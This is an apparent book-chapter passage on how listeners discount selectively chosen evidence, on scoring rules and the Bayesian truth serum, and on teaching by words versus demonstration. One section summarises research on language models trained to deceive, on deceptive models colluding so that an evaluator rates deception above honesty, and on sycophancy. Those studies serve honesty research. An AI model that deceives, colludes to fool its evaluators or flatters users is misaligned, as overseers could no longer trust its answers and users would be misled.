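The contestants in the Stick Contest mislead the judge by choosing which truth to reveal. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of an investigator funded by a drug company, who reports that some patients improved and leaves out that most didn't. They simulated listeners who heard such reports. Listeners who assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them learned quickly from helpful speakers, but persuasive speakers easily misled them. Listeners who allowed for an agenda, and considered what else the speaker could have said, got closer to the truth even when the speaker cared only about persuading. However, they needed more reports to get there, which is a disadvantage when the speaker turns out to be helpful.

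How much a listener should discount a true statement depends on how many statements the speaker had to choose from. Suppose a good restaurant pleases 70 per cent of its customers, a bad one pleases 30 per cent, and a restaurant is equally likely to be either. The owner puts one favourable review in the window. If only one customer had written a review, a passer-by should conclude that the restaurant is good with probability 0.70. If the owner had three reviews to pick from, the probability falls to 0.60. With ten it is 0.51, because even a bad restaurant will almost always get at least one favourable review out of ten.

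Farina and colleagues tested this in an experiment with the same structure. A sender saw up to 50 pieces of evidence about a hidden number and could show a receiver either one or up to three of them. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. When senders had more evidence to choose from, they chose more favourable evidence and receivers became more sceptical, but receivers still guessed too high in every version of the game. Their errors were similar in size whether senders had held back bad evidence or picked out good evidence.

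A minority of senders consistently withheld their most favourable evidence when the hidden number was low, even though the evidence was real. Farina and colleagues call these senders *deception averse*. Because of them, the evidence was more informative to receivers than it would have been if every sender had cared only about money.

Receivers in this experiment also had a large advantage over most listeners, because they knew exactly how much evidence the sender had seen. Someone reading a review in a restaurant window, for example, has to guess. Farina and colleagues gave receivers this information so that their mistakes couldn't come from misjudging the amount of evidence.

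A listener who verified every sentence could still end up with the belief the speaker wanted, because speakers can persuade by choosing which true facts to share. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, found in a randomised experiment that false information changed people's opinions no more than accurate information chosen to favour one side.

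### Advice or a look at the answer

A listener who suspects an agenda can also look for evidence that the speaker didn't produce for an audience. Watson and Morgan studied this in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, an online experiment in which two players answered the same questions. The second player made a first attempt, then saw either advice from the first player or the answer that player had given, which the researchers called "spying". Depending on the version, the payments encouraged cooperation, competition, or neither.

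When the players were competing, advice was least honest and second players were least influenced by what they saw. When second players could choose, they preferred spying on the first player's actual answer to getting advice. An actual answer can be wrong, but it shows what the first player really thought, because they gave it to earn money and not to influence anyone.

Spying influenced the second player more than advice did when the player couldn't choose between them, as one would expect. When the player could choose, advice had more influence, regardless of the payments. Watson and Morgan hadn't predicted this. Perhaps people who ask for advice are already inclined to trust it, which would make it hard to compare the two kinds of evidence whenever listeners can choose.

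### Agendas that nobody has announced

A judge who didn't know what the contestants wanted could learn something about their goals from the sticks they showed. In an appendix, Barnett and colleagues describe a listener who jointly infers the state of the world and the speaker's wish to persuade, just as the listener in the polite-speech model infers how kind the speaker is trying to be.

Suppose the judge thinks a contestant is equally likely to be neutral or to want a high average. A neutral contestant shows a stick at random, and one who wants a high average shows the longest. If the contestant shows a nine-inch stick, the probability of an agenda rises to 0.80, because a random stick is rarely that long. If the stick is six inches long, the probability falls to 0.41. Speakers who want to hide an agenda therefore have a reason to hold back their best evidence. Some participants had thought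 of this, and one explained their choice of sticks as "show some variation to gain trust".

Liars must choose between claims that earn more and claims that are harder to detect. Suppose people toss ten coins in private and earn a dollar for each head they report, and one person in ten lies. If liars always claim ten heads, a listener who hears "ten" should be 99 per cent sure it is a lie, since honest players almost never get ten. If liars always claim seven, the probability after hearing "seven" is only 49 per cent. In models of lying, the liar considers which claims the listener would doubt, and the listener considers which claims a liar would choose. Oktar and colleagues note that RSA uses the same layered reasoning, but that models of lying assume the two sides are pure opponents.

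A liar who always says seven is soon detected, because after three sevens in a row the probability that the speaker is lying is 99 per cent. The listener can detect the agenda from the speaker's words alone, without anyone mentioning money, but only because everybody knows how often coins come up heads. Similarly, the judge could recognise a suspiciously long stick only by knowing how long sticks usually are. The walker at the fork doesn't know what the paths are usually like, so can't detect an agenda this way.

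Knowing how a speaker distorts the facts can be nearly as useful as knowing the facts. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) analyses speakers who want to persuade a listener whatever the facts are. If the listener knows which claims the speaker would make in each situation, they can work backwards from a false claim to the situations that could have prompted it. For example, if a general always reports conquering the province after a win and a draw after a loss, a report of a draw reveals a defeat. The listener can also learn the speaker's habits over a long exchange, although a speaker who realises this could start to behave differently.

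More messages don't always help listeners detect a speaker's agenda. In *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023), the listener is unsure about both the facts and the kind of speaker, and a bad speaker sends the messages that a good one would send if the facts were different. Suppose a good guide recommends the safe path 80 per cent of the time, and a bad one recommends the dangerous path just as often. If a guide recommends the left path about 80 per cent of the time, the guide could be good and the left path safe, or the guide could be bad and the right path safe. A walker who started out 90 per cent sure that the guide was good will end up 90 per cent sure that left is safe, while one who started at 30 per cent will end up at 30 per cent, even after both hear the same thousand recommendations. The paper shows that listeners can go on disagreeing like this however many messages they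 receive.

More than fifty years of research in social psychology suggests that people are not very good at detecting deception, although they might still do better than these models suggest, perhaps by noticing hesitation or a change of tone. *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people can infer an agenda from a speaker's choice of evidence. Participants guessed the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues given by someone who knew where it was. The clue-giver never lied, but might be helpful, choose clues at random, or try to mislead participants in one of two ways. Some participants read a description of the clue-giver beforehand, and others had to work out from the clues which kind they had.

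Participants did almost as well as an ideal Bayesian reasoner when the clue-giver was helpful, even without the description. They also usually recognised when the clue-giver was unhelpful, but they struggled to identify how they were being misled and so couldn't correct for it. Overall, they assumed that the clue-giver meant to help until they received explicit feedback, and even then they adjusted too little.

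The clues in this game were not sentences, so the result may not carry over exactly to conversation. Still, it differs greatly from the results of the credit card studies. People who knew about a bonus reduced their trust by roughly the right amount, while people who had only the evidence could often tell that something was wrong but not which way to correct for it. A suspicious listener will therefore usually learn more by finding out who pays the speaker than by studying what the speaker says.

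## Whether payment can make honest answers the rational choice

A listener who worries about who pays the speaker can also offer to pay the speaker. In the cheap-talk model, the mechanic earned nothing for being accurate. If the driver could reward accuracy, honesty might become the mechanic's best choice, and the driver wouldn't have to assume that the mechanic was honest.

### Paying for an accurate probability

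Rosa's neighbour wants to know how likely she thinks it is to rain on Saturday. He could promise her $100 multiplied by the probability she gives to whichever outcome occurs, rain or no rain. But if she thinks the chance of rain is 0.3, she would expect to earn more by saying that rain is impossible ($70) than by telling the truth ($58).

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment that speakers maximise, on average, by reporting the probability they really believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950, and Leonard Savage set out a general theory of such rules in 1971. Under Brier's *quadratic rule*, someone who reports a probability $q$ receives $1-(1-q)^2$ of the maximum payment if the event happens and $1-q^2$ if it doesn't. If the speaker's real probability is $p$, the expected payment is:

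$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] + (1-p)\big[1-q^2\big] = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

The speaker controls only the last term, which is smallest when $q = p$. With a maximum of $100, Rosa can expect $79 if she says 0.3, $75 if she says 0.5 and $70 if she says 0. The neighbour no longer has to rely on her caring about honesty. But a small lie, such as saying 0.4, would cost her only $1 on average.

### When money is worth more in the rain

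If it rains on Saturday, Rosa will sell no ice cream, and an extra dollar will be worth more to her than on a sunny day. Write $k$ for how many times more. She now maximises:

$$pk\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] + (1-p)\big[1-q^2\big]$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $q$ is $2pk(1-q) - 2(1-p)q$. Setting it to zero gives her best report:

$$q = \frac{pk}{pk + 1 - p}$$

If Rosa believes the chance of rain is 0.3 and values money twice as much in the rain, she reports 0.6/1.3, or 0.46. The neighbour would hear the same number from quite different people:

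| Real probability of rain | Value of a dollar in the rain, compared with a dry day | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 0.46 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Another scoring rule wouldn't help. For any payment that depends on the rain, Rosa's expected value is 1.3 times that of someone who gives rain a probability of 0.46 and values money equally whether or not it rains, so the two always make the same choice. This is Ramsey's problem again, because a difference in what people want can make up for a difference in what they believe.

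Economists call preferences like Rosa's *state-dependent*. In 1988, the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (collected in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) that a speaker's wants can affect the reported probability even apart from the payment for reporting it. Making the payment small doesn't solve this, because each dollar is still worth twice as much to Rosa if it rains. The neighbour could instead ask someone whose other income doesn't depend on the weather, or arrange for Rosa to insure her takings first. Insurance works only if money is her sole reason for caring about rain.

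### Payments that need fewer assumptions

The quadratic rule also assumes that speakers care only about the average payment. A cautious person will shift their report towards 0.5, because reporting 0.5 pays $75 whatever happens. Someone who believes 0.3 and values a payment by its square root would report about 0.35.

The *binarized scoring rule*, which Hossain and Okui popularised in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, solves this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. A better report raises the chance of winning, so people should report truthfully whatever their attitude to risk. Edi Karni proposed another approach in 2009, based on a choice between two bets. Rosa names the chance of winning at which she would be equally happy with a lottery ticket or a bet that pays the same prize if it rains. In the "clock" version, the ticket's chance of winning rises until she says she prefers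 the ticket. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* reports that this version is more accurate than asking for the number directly if enough participants are naive.

Neither method corrects for state-dependent preferences. With $k = 2$, Rosa's expected value is 0.6 for the prize if it rains and $1.3r$ for a ticket with a chance $r$ of winning. She therefore switches to the ticket at $r = 0.46$, and would also report 0.46 under the binarized rule.

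To recover Rosa's real belief, the neighbour needs separate evidence about $k$. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) gets this evidence from what people would prefer under a hypothetical probability distribution. For example, the neighbour could ask what Rosa would report under the quadratic rule if she knew that the chance of rain was 0.5. She would say 0.67, which implies that $k$ is 2, and he could then work back from her actual report of 0.46 to her belief of 0.3. But because the 0.5 chance is hypothetical, he can't pay her for this answer and has to trust it. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* adds that the 1983 theory relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and doesn't guarantee a unique result, although a related set of axioms does. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When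 Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) presents an experiment designed to elicit the beliefs of people like Rosa, provided they satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

### When the answer affects what happens

Unlike Rosa, who gains nothing from the neighbour's plans, Victor, the guide with a café on the left path, has a stake in the walker's decision. Suppose the walker pays him by the quadratic rule once they know whether the left path was safe, and takes that path if he puts its chance of being safe at 0.5 or more. If Victor thinks the chance is 0.2, saying 0.5 costs him on average $(0.5-0.2)^2$, or 9 per cent, of the maximum payment. If he would earn $9 from the walker's visit, the maximum has to be more than $100 to keep him honest. If he thought the chance was 0.4, it would have to be more than $900. The walker also needs to know roughly what the visit is worth to him, which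 was one of the unknowns that payment was supposed to make unimportant.

A speaker may also be able to change the event they are predicting. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) cites earlier work on students who might fail a test on purpose because researchers are paying them to predict their results. Suppose a student who tries to pass has a 60 per cent chance of passing, and the quadratic rule pays up to $10 for the prediction. The student can expect $7.60 for an honest prediction, but could instead plan to fail, predict failure and collect $10. If passing the test pays $3, trying to pass brings the expected total to $9.40, so failing still pays more. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay for the test or the prediction doesn't help, because it halves the expected total from either plan and failing remains the better choice.

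### Whether paid answers are more accurate

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, tested whether people report truthfully under the binarized rule. When participants had clear information about the incentives, more than 40 per cent of their reports were false, and only 15 per cent of participants were consistently truthful. They tended to report probabilities too close to the middle of the scale, apparently because they misjudged how the payments worked. They were most truthful when the researchers withheld the details of the payments. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), the same researchers report that most people also failed to pick the best option when choosing directly among the payments. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the bias towards the middle in a replication report, but by reanalysing the original data rather than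 running a new experiment.

*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared two paid methods, the binarized rule and a version of the choice between bets, with an unpaid question. Both paid methods took participants more time and effort and reduced accuracy, the binarized rule by more than the choice between bets. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the study, participants who were good with numbers made smaller errors with the choice between bets but not with the binarized rule.

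These results are a good reason not to use complicated payments when people have no motive to lie. They are weaker evidence about Victor, because participants in these experiments had nothing to gain by misleading the researchers. Asking them without payment already worked fairly well, and the payments mostly added a chance of misunderstanding.

### Answers that nobody can check

A scoring rule needs an outcome, such as rain, to compare with the report. If a manager asks whether the staff prefer tea or coffee, no later event will settle whether they answered truthfully. Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) pays people for such answers by comparing them with everyone else's. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Someone who answers $k$ receives:

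$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of the group that gave answer $j$, $y_j$ is this person's prediction of that share, and $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part rewards a person for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

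This can reward honesty because people's tastes are evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone knows that in half of all large offices 80 per cent of staff prefer coffee to tea, and in the other half 40 per cent do. A person who prefers coffee is more likely to work in an 80 per cent office, and should predict that 67 per cent of colleagues prefer it. A person who prefers tea should predict 50 per cent. If this is an 80 per cent office, the geometric mean of the predictions for coffee is 63 per cent. The answer "coffee" then scores $\ln(0.80/0.63)$, or 0.24, and "tea" scores −0.59.

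Nobody knows which kind of office they are in, so the next table averages over both kinds, using each person's beliefs and assuming that everyone else is honest.

| Real preference | Expected score for "coffee" | Expected score for "tea" |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Tea | −0.19 | 0.11 |

Coffee drinkers and tea drinkers both do better by telling the truth. The manager doesn't need to know what share of staff prefer coffee in different offices, but the staff have to start from the same beliefs about it, an assumption called a *common prior*. They also must have no other information about their colleagues' tastes. A tea drinker who has seen the office's very large coffee bill will expect "coffee" to score 0.24 and "tea" −0.59, so they have a reason to lie. The manager can't tell from the answer "coffee" whether this person likes coffee or just believes that colleagues do.

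An honest group also gets the same scores as one in which everybody gives the opposite answer and adjusts their predictions to match. The second group fits the evidence equally well, as Nora's mirror image did at the fork.

The method seems to make answers more honest in studies where researchers can check honesty in some other way. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, mainly asked people which items they recognised from lists that included invented ones. People claimed to recognise fewer invented items when their payment depended on their truth-serum scores. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum*, found more honest answers in large online surveys where they knew roughly how honest answers should be distributed. The payments also changed answers to a marketing question, but nobody could check whether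 the new answers were more honest.

### Rewarding language models for honest answers

The truth serum belongs to a family of methods called *peer prediction*, which score a person's answer by comparing it with other people's. An early version from 2005 required the organiser to know the common prior. Researchers have recently used these methods to train language models, replacing the payment with a reward that makes high-scoring answers more likely.

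Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps another model, the "expert", predict a third model's answer. If $A_s$ is the answer they are scoring and $A_t$ is the one the expert has to predict, the score is:

$$\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t)$$

Training a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive lowered its accuracy. Training it on peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and the scoring used no correct answers. In mathematics, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across subject areas, but the correlation was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

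Qiu and colleagues call the common prior unrealistic, and prove that a large and varied enough pool of models and experts can approximately replace it. The proof doesn't cover collusion. When two or more of the four participating models were deceptive, an expert with 7 billion parameters scored deception above honesty. A much smaller expert still favoured honesty with two deceptive models, but gave mixed results with three.

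Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 answers from one model and treated them as the group. After training, a 3-billion-parameter model changed its answer under pressure from the user on 4 per cent of questions, down from 23 per cent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Training made little difference on this test for three of the five models they tried.

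The model may not have improved for the reason the theory gives. Rewarding only the predictions, which gives no direct reason to answer honestly, worked nearly as well. A variant called Robust BTS, which has a stronger theoretical guarantee of honesty in small groups, did not reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that giving rare answers a larger reward matters most, but they ran each version only once. They also note that the reward favours answers that match the model's beliefs, so a model with a false belief would keep it.

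In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have several models judge whether answers are correct, and reward each pair of judges for how closely their verdicts vary together. Rewarding agreement alone would be worse, because models could agree on a wrong answer. Suppose two judges see ten answers, five of them correct. The researchers count how often both say "correct", how often both say "incorrect", and how often the judges disagree in each direction. They multiply the two counts of agreement and subtract the product of the two counts of disagreement. If both judges are right every time, the result is 5 × 5 − 0 × 0, or 25. If either judge always says "correct", the result is zero.

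The payment is the product of the scores from two separate sets of answers, so it can't be negative on average. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10 per cent over existing methods. But a judge who reverses every verdict scores −25 on each set and so earns 625, the same as an honest judge. Both this method and the truth serum therefore work only if the models start out closer to telling the truth than to reversing it.

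### What the listener still has to assume

With a scoring rule, Rosa's neighbour no longer has to assume that she values honesty, but he does have to assume that she understands the payment, values a dollar equally in any weather, and has no other stake in her answer. The truth serum also works when the manager has no way to check the answers, but it requires assumptions about what the staff believe about one another and whether they have coordinated.

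Some of these assumptions are easier to investigate than a person's honesty. The neighbour knows that Rosa sells ice cream, so he can guess that 0.46 is too high. He can correct it if he can estimate how much money she loses on a wet Saturday. If a stranger gave him the same number, he wouldn't know whether to raise or lower it.

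## How language and demonstration compare in experiments

Instead of asking Rosa about the rain, her neighbour could watch whether she loads her ice-cream van on Saturday morning. He would not have to correct a number she had reason to inflate, but he would have to work out what the loading meant. Most experiments that directly compare telling with showing come from research on teaching, where one person tries to pass on what they know.

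### When teacher and learner see different things

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, paired people in a game where a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. Circles added points, squares subtracted points and triangles were worth nothing. The colour determined how many points a circle added or a square subtracted. The learner could see the shapes and colours but not their values.

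After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. Every teacher could see what each object was worth, but only half could also see its shape and colour. The table shows the average total score of the 164 pairs after ten rounds.

| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw shapes, colours and values | Teacher saw values only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
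| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone without seeing the values also averaged 59, so chatting with a teacher who couldn't see the shapes and colours was no better than having no teacher. A teacher who could see them might write that pink circles were worth the most, which the learner could use in every later round. Without seeing them, a teacher had to write things like "first one was -7", which described one object that the learner might never see again. Demonstrators didn't have this problem, because they went for the valuable objects and learners could see what those objects had in common.

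Chat and demonstration produced almost the same score when both players saw everything, but learners seem to have learned different things from them. The researchers estimated what each learner valued from their choices in the last three rounds, using a method much like inverse reinforcement learning. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to value circles of any colour. Only learners whose chat partners could see the colours gave enough extra weight to the most valuable circles. A teacher may pick up a pink circle because it is pink, because it is a circle, or both, and a chat message can specify which.

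### Simple rules and complicated ones

If words are better at specifying a rule, they should help more when the rule is complicated. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 208 pairs playing a similar game. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and filled or hollow, making eight kinds, each worth plus or minus one point. The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as colour. Harder rules combined two features, for example making "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" the good objects, and the hardest rules used all three. At the end, learners said what they thought each kind was worth.

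Language did better overall, and its advantage was larger for harder rules. In the fitted regression, the odds of a correct answer were 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the middle ones and 3.6 times for the hardest.

The number of possible rules helps to explain this. Eight kinds of object, each either good or bad, allow 256 rules. A demonstration that reveals the value of five kinds still leaves eight rules possible, while the sentence about filled pink and hollow blue shapes leaves one. A learner who has only the demonstration has to guess among the eight, and people usually guess a simple rule. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to report simpler rules than the true one, although the statistical evidence for a difference from the language group was weak.

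A second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the shapes, colours and fills from half the teachers. As in 2020, this made teaching by language much less effective but had little effect on demonstration. Even for the simplest rules, pairs who chatted without these features scored worse than pairs who used demonstrations. Teachers who couldn't see the features knew exactly which objects were good but had no general way to describe them.

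Demonstrators mostly just played the game well, and 75 per cent of their demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the round. With the middle rules, they found the game easy but their learners found it hard. Language teachers and their learners both found it easy when the teacher could see the features and hard otherwise. Learners have to work out the rule themselves from a demonstration, whereas a teacher who describes the rule has to put it into words the learner can use.

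### Teaching between neural networks

People who play these games already share a language. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) used pairs of neural networks that had to develop a language from scratch. The networks played a version of the signaling bandits game described earlier, in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The teacher knew these values, and the student had to choose the most valuable of three objects.

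In the language condition, the teacher could send up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, which acquired meaning only through training. In the demonstration condition, it could send two examples, each showing three objects and the teacher's choice among them. Yu and colleagues made the task harder by increasing the number of colours and shapes from three of each to six.

With three of each, students taught by demonstration did better on combinations of values absent from training. As the number rose, students taught by demonstration did worse, while those taught by language improved and overtook them, with only a small drop at six of each. Yu and colleagues predict from this that people may also do better with demonstrations when a task is very simple.

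The result on the easy task may have another explanation. Three colours and three shapes allow only 36 ways of assigning the values, and the networks trained on about 29 of these (80 per cent). Both kinds of student did equally well on the assignments they had trained on, so the language networks seem to have memorised them instead of developing a code that worked for new ones. Six colours and six shapes allow 518,400 assignments, which are much harder to memorise. The human pairs in the 2023 experiment already shared a language, and with the simplest rules they did about as well by talking as by demonstrating.

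Language also remained more effective than demonstration when training data was limited. When Yu and colleagues trained the networks on only 5 per cent of the assignments, students taught by demonstration did no better than chance, while those taught by language still did considerably better. One language teacher trained this way used only two messages for all the hundreds of assignments, so each message must have conveyed something general, such as which colours tended to be good.

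### What language passes on

In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019) measured how much of what a person has learned can be passed on in words. Each teacher clicked on 50 pictures of creatures to find out which ones belonged to an invented species, then explained the species to a student in an open chat. Teacher and student then separately picked out members of the species from 50 new pictures.

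Students were on average only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, and the chat took 57 seconds less than the teachers had spent studying. Part of that time difference may come from the design, since teachers had to click on every picture. The experiment also compared language with labelled pictures that nobody had selected for teaching, so it can't establish that language works better than a good demonstration.

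The students' mistakes are more relevant to what speech reveals about belief. Chopra and colleagues found that students disagreed with their own teachers on an average of 11.1 of the 50 pictures, compared with 13.5 for other teachers who had taught the same species. The students had therefore picked up some of their own teachers' beliefs, including false ones. They could not tell which of these beliefs were false, and nobody asked them to.

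### People act differently when they are showing

The demonstrators in these games knew that someone was watching to learn from them. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that demonstrators don't know this, or that knowing it doesn't change what they do. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people who were only doing a task with people who were showing someone else how to do it.

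Their model of showing starts with an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. This observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function $R$ from the path $j$ that the demonstrator takes. The demonstrator then favours paths that would lead this observer to the right answer:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

This is the RSA speaker rule without utterance costs, except that a path replaces the utterance and ordinary goal-directed behaviour replaces literal meaning.

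In one experiment, 58 people moved across a grid to a goal. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player two points, and everyone knew which colours were safe. Half of the participants only had to earn points, while the others also had to show a partner which colours were safe, and the partner's later points counted towards their pay.

People who were only doing the task took short routes. Those who were showing it visited a wider variety of safe colours and often looped back over them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. Despite the detours, the two groups earned about the same number of points. An existing algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning recovered the rewards more accurately from the showing group, although it assumed that everyone was just doing the task.

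A path can reveal beliefs too. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, describe a game with green "jumper" tiles that could carry a player over the next square. The tiles were strong on some grids, where they worked three times in four, and weak on others, where they worked one time in four. Players who had to show a partner which kind they had made risky jumps more often, even though they would land on a red square and lose ten points if the jump failed. Someone who takes such a risk presumably expects the jump to work. But the partner can draw this conclusion only by assuming that the player wants to avoid losing points, since someone who enjoyed risk might also jump from a weak tile.

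Other participants then watched the recordings and guessed whether the tiles were strong or weak. Their odds of being right were more than twice as high if the player had been showing instead of just playing. Telling observers that the player was trying to communicate made no difference. In a version with coloured tiles, watching a player who was showing multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while knowing that the player meant to show multiplied them by only 1.14. So observers did better mainly because players acted differently when they were showing.

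Knowing the intention seems to matter more when an action is hard to explain otherwise. Ho and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which infants saw an adult switch on a light by touching it with their head. When the adult first caught the infants' attention, the infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands were free than if they were holding a blanket. When the adult did not address the infants, the researchers found no such difference. As with Laura's "some", the meaning depends on what else the person could have done and whether they were trying to communicate.

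Language and demonstration therefore differ less than they seem to. Bohn and Frank, in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, point out that the usual assumptions about speakers, including that they cooperate and choose among alternatives, should in principle apply to communication without words. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* treats understanding the other's mind as a requirement for both teacher and learner in a demonstration. An observer who assumes cooperation and choice among alternatives can misjudge a demonstrator in the same way that a listener can misjudge a speaker.

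### Mistaking doing for showing

A park keeper crosses a park while a newcomer watches to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The path is always allowed. If the grass is also allowed, a keeper who is just crossing is equally likely to take either route, while one who is showing the newcomer the rule will always take the grass. Seeing the keeper take the path is therefore weak evidence that the grass is off limits if the keeper is just crossing, but conclusive evidence if the keeper is showing the rule.

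In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) use an example like this to ask whether it is worse to mistake someone who is showing for someone who is just doing, or the reverse. Suppose the newcomer starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If the keeper takes the path, a newcomer who assumes the keeper is just crossing puts the probability that the grass is allowed at 1/3, and one who assumes the keeper is showing puts it at zero. The next table gives the average squared error of the newcomer's probability, which is the penalty under Brier's rule.

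| What the keeper is doing | Newcomer assumes just crossing | Newcomer assumes showing |
|---|---|---|
| Just crossing | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Showing | 0.06 | 0 |

Assuming that the keeper is just crossing is the safer mistake. It leaves an error of 0.06 when the keeper is really showing, while the opposite mistake leaves an error of 0.25. Milli and Dragan proved that the four cases come in this order, allowing for ties, whenever the two people share the same payoff $U$:

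$$U(\text{show},\text{expect show}) \ge U(\text{show},\text{expect do}) \ge U(\text{do},\text{expect do}) \ge U(\text{do},\text{expect show})$$

The first word in each pair is what the demonstrator does, and the second is what the observer expects. The outer two inequalities hold because an observer always does at least as well with the right model of the demonstrator as with the wrong one. The middle one holds because showing is, by definition, at least as helpful as doing to an observer who expects doing. The proof depends on the shared payoff, so it doesn't cover a keeper who wants the newcomer to stay off the grass.

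They then tested simulated observers on the paths people took in the coloured-tile experiment. As predicted, the observer that expected showing did badly with people who were only doing the task. It also did slightly worse than the other observer with people who were trying to show the task, though this difference was not statistically significant. When simulated demonstrators followed the model of showing exactly, the observer that expected showing did better.

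Real people apparently didn't follow the model closely enough. Only 70 per cent of those who were supposed to be showing fitted the model of showing better than the model of doing. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the observer that expected showing dropped to 90 per cent accuracy. It was still more accurate than the other observer, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

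Giving the observer a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help. Milli and Dragan proved that it can even do harm, using an example whose numbers can be illustrated with nine people in a kitchen. Of the three who want tea, one hesitates in the doorway, and of the six who want coffee, two hesitate. An observer wrongly assumes that tea and coffee are equally popular.

If this observer correctly believes that a third of each group hesitates, they will estimate a 50 per cent chance that someone who hesitates wants coffee. If they wrongly believe that two thirds of the coffee drinkers hesitate, they will estimate 67 per cent, which is correct because two of the three people who hesitated want coffee. The mistake about behaviour cancels the mistake about how many people want each drink. A model that predicts very well what people say or do, as RSA did in the 2012 game, may therefore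 still be poor at inferring what they want.

### What the scores leave out

Most of these experiments measure how much a learner finds out about a game. The teachers generally knew the right answer and earned more when the learner did well, so what they believed, what was true and what they wanted the learner to do all matched. If one learner concludes that the teacher knows pink circles are valuable, and another concludes that the teacher just likes them, both collect pink circles and get the same score.

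The comparisons in FlightPref and Masked IRL measured how well a program learned someone's preferences, but only when nobody had false beliefs about the flights or the objects on the table. The teachers in Chopra and colleagues' study had false beliefs, but everyone knew what they wanted. In the jumper game, observers inferred what the player believed, but they already knew how many points each square was worth. None of these studies asked an observer to infer both a belief and a desire when the two could vary independently.

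### An experiment that would separate belief from desire

Researchers could test this with the two cupboards. They would show each participant where the tea and coffee were, then secretly swap the drinks for half the participants. They would assign each person a drink at random and pay them for bringing it back. Before each person set off, the researchers would ask them privately where they thought each drink was, to check that those in the swapped group held a false belief.

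Observers would see what was really in the cupboards and know that half the participants were mistaken about it. Some observers would see only which door a participant opened first, others would be told only what the participant said about what they were doing, and the rest would get both. Each observer would then divide 100 points among the four combinations of drink and belief. Since observers have no reason to lie, a plain question would probably work better than a complicated scoring rule.

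The next table shows how often an ideal observer would be right if people said only which drink they were getting. In the rows with lies, half the people who want coffee say they want tea, but everyone still opens the door they think hides the drink they want.

| Evidence | Right about the drink | Right about the belief | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Honest words only | 100% | 50% | 50% |
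| Honest words and door | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Words with some lies | 75% | 50% | 38% |
| Words with some lies, and door | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Researchers need to score observers' answers about the drink, the belief and the combination separately. If they counted only how often observers got both right, the door and the honest words would score equally, even though the words establish which drink the person wants and the door establishes neither the drink nor the belief.

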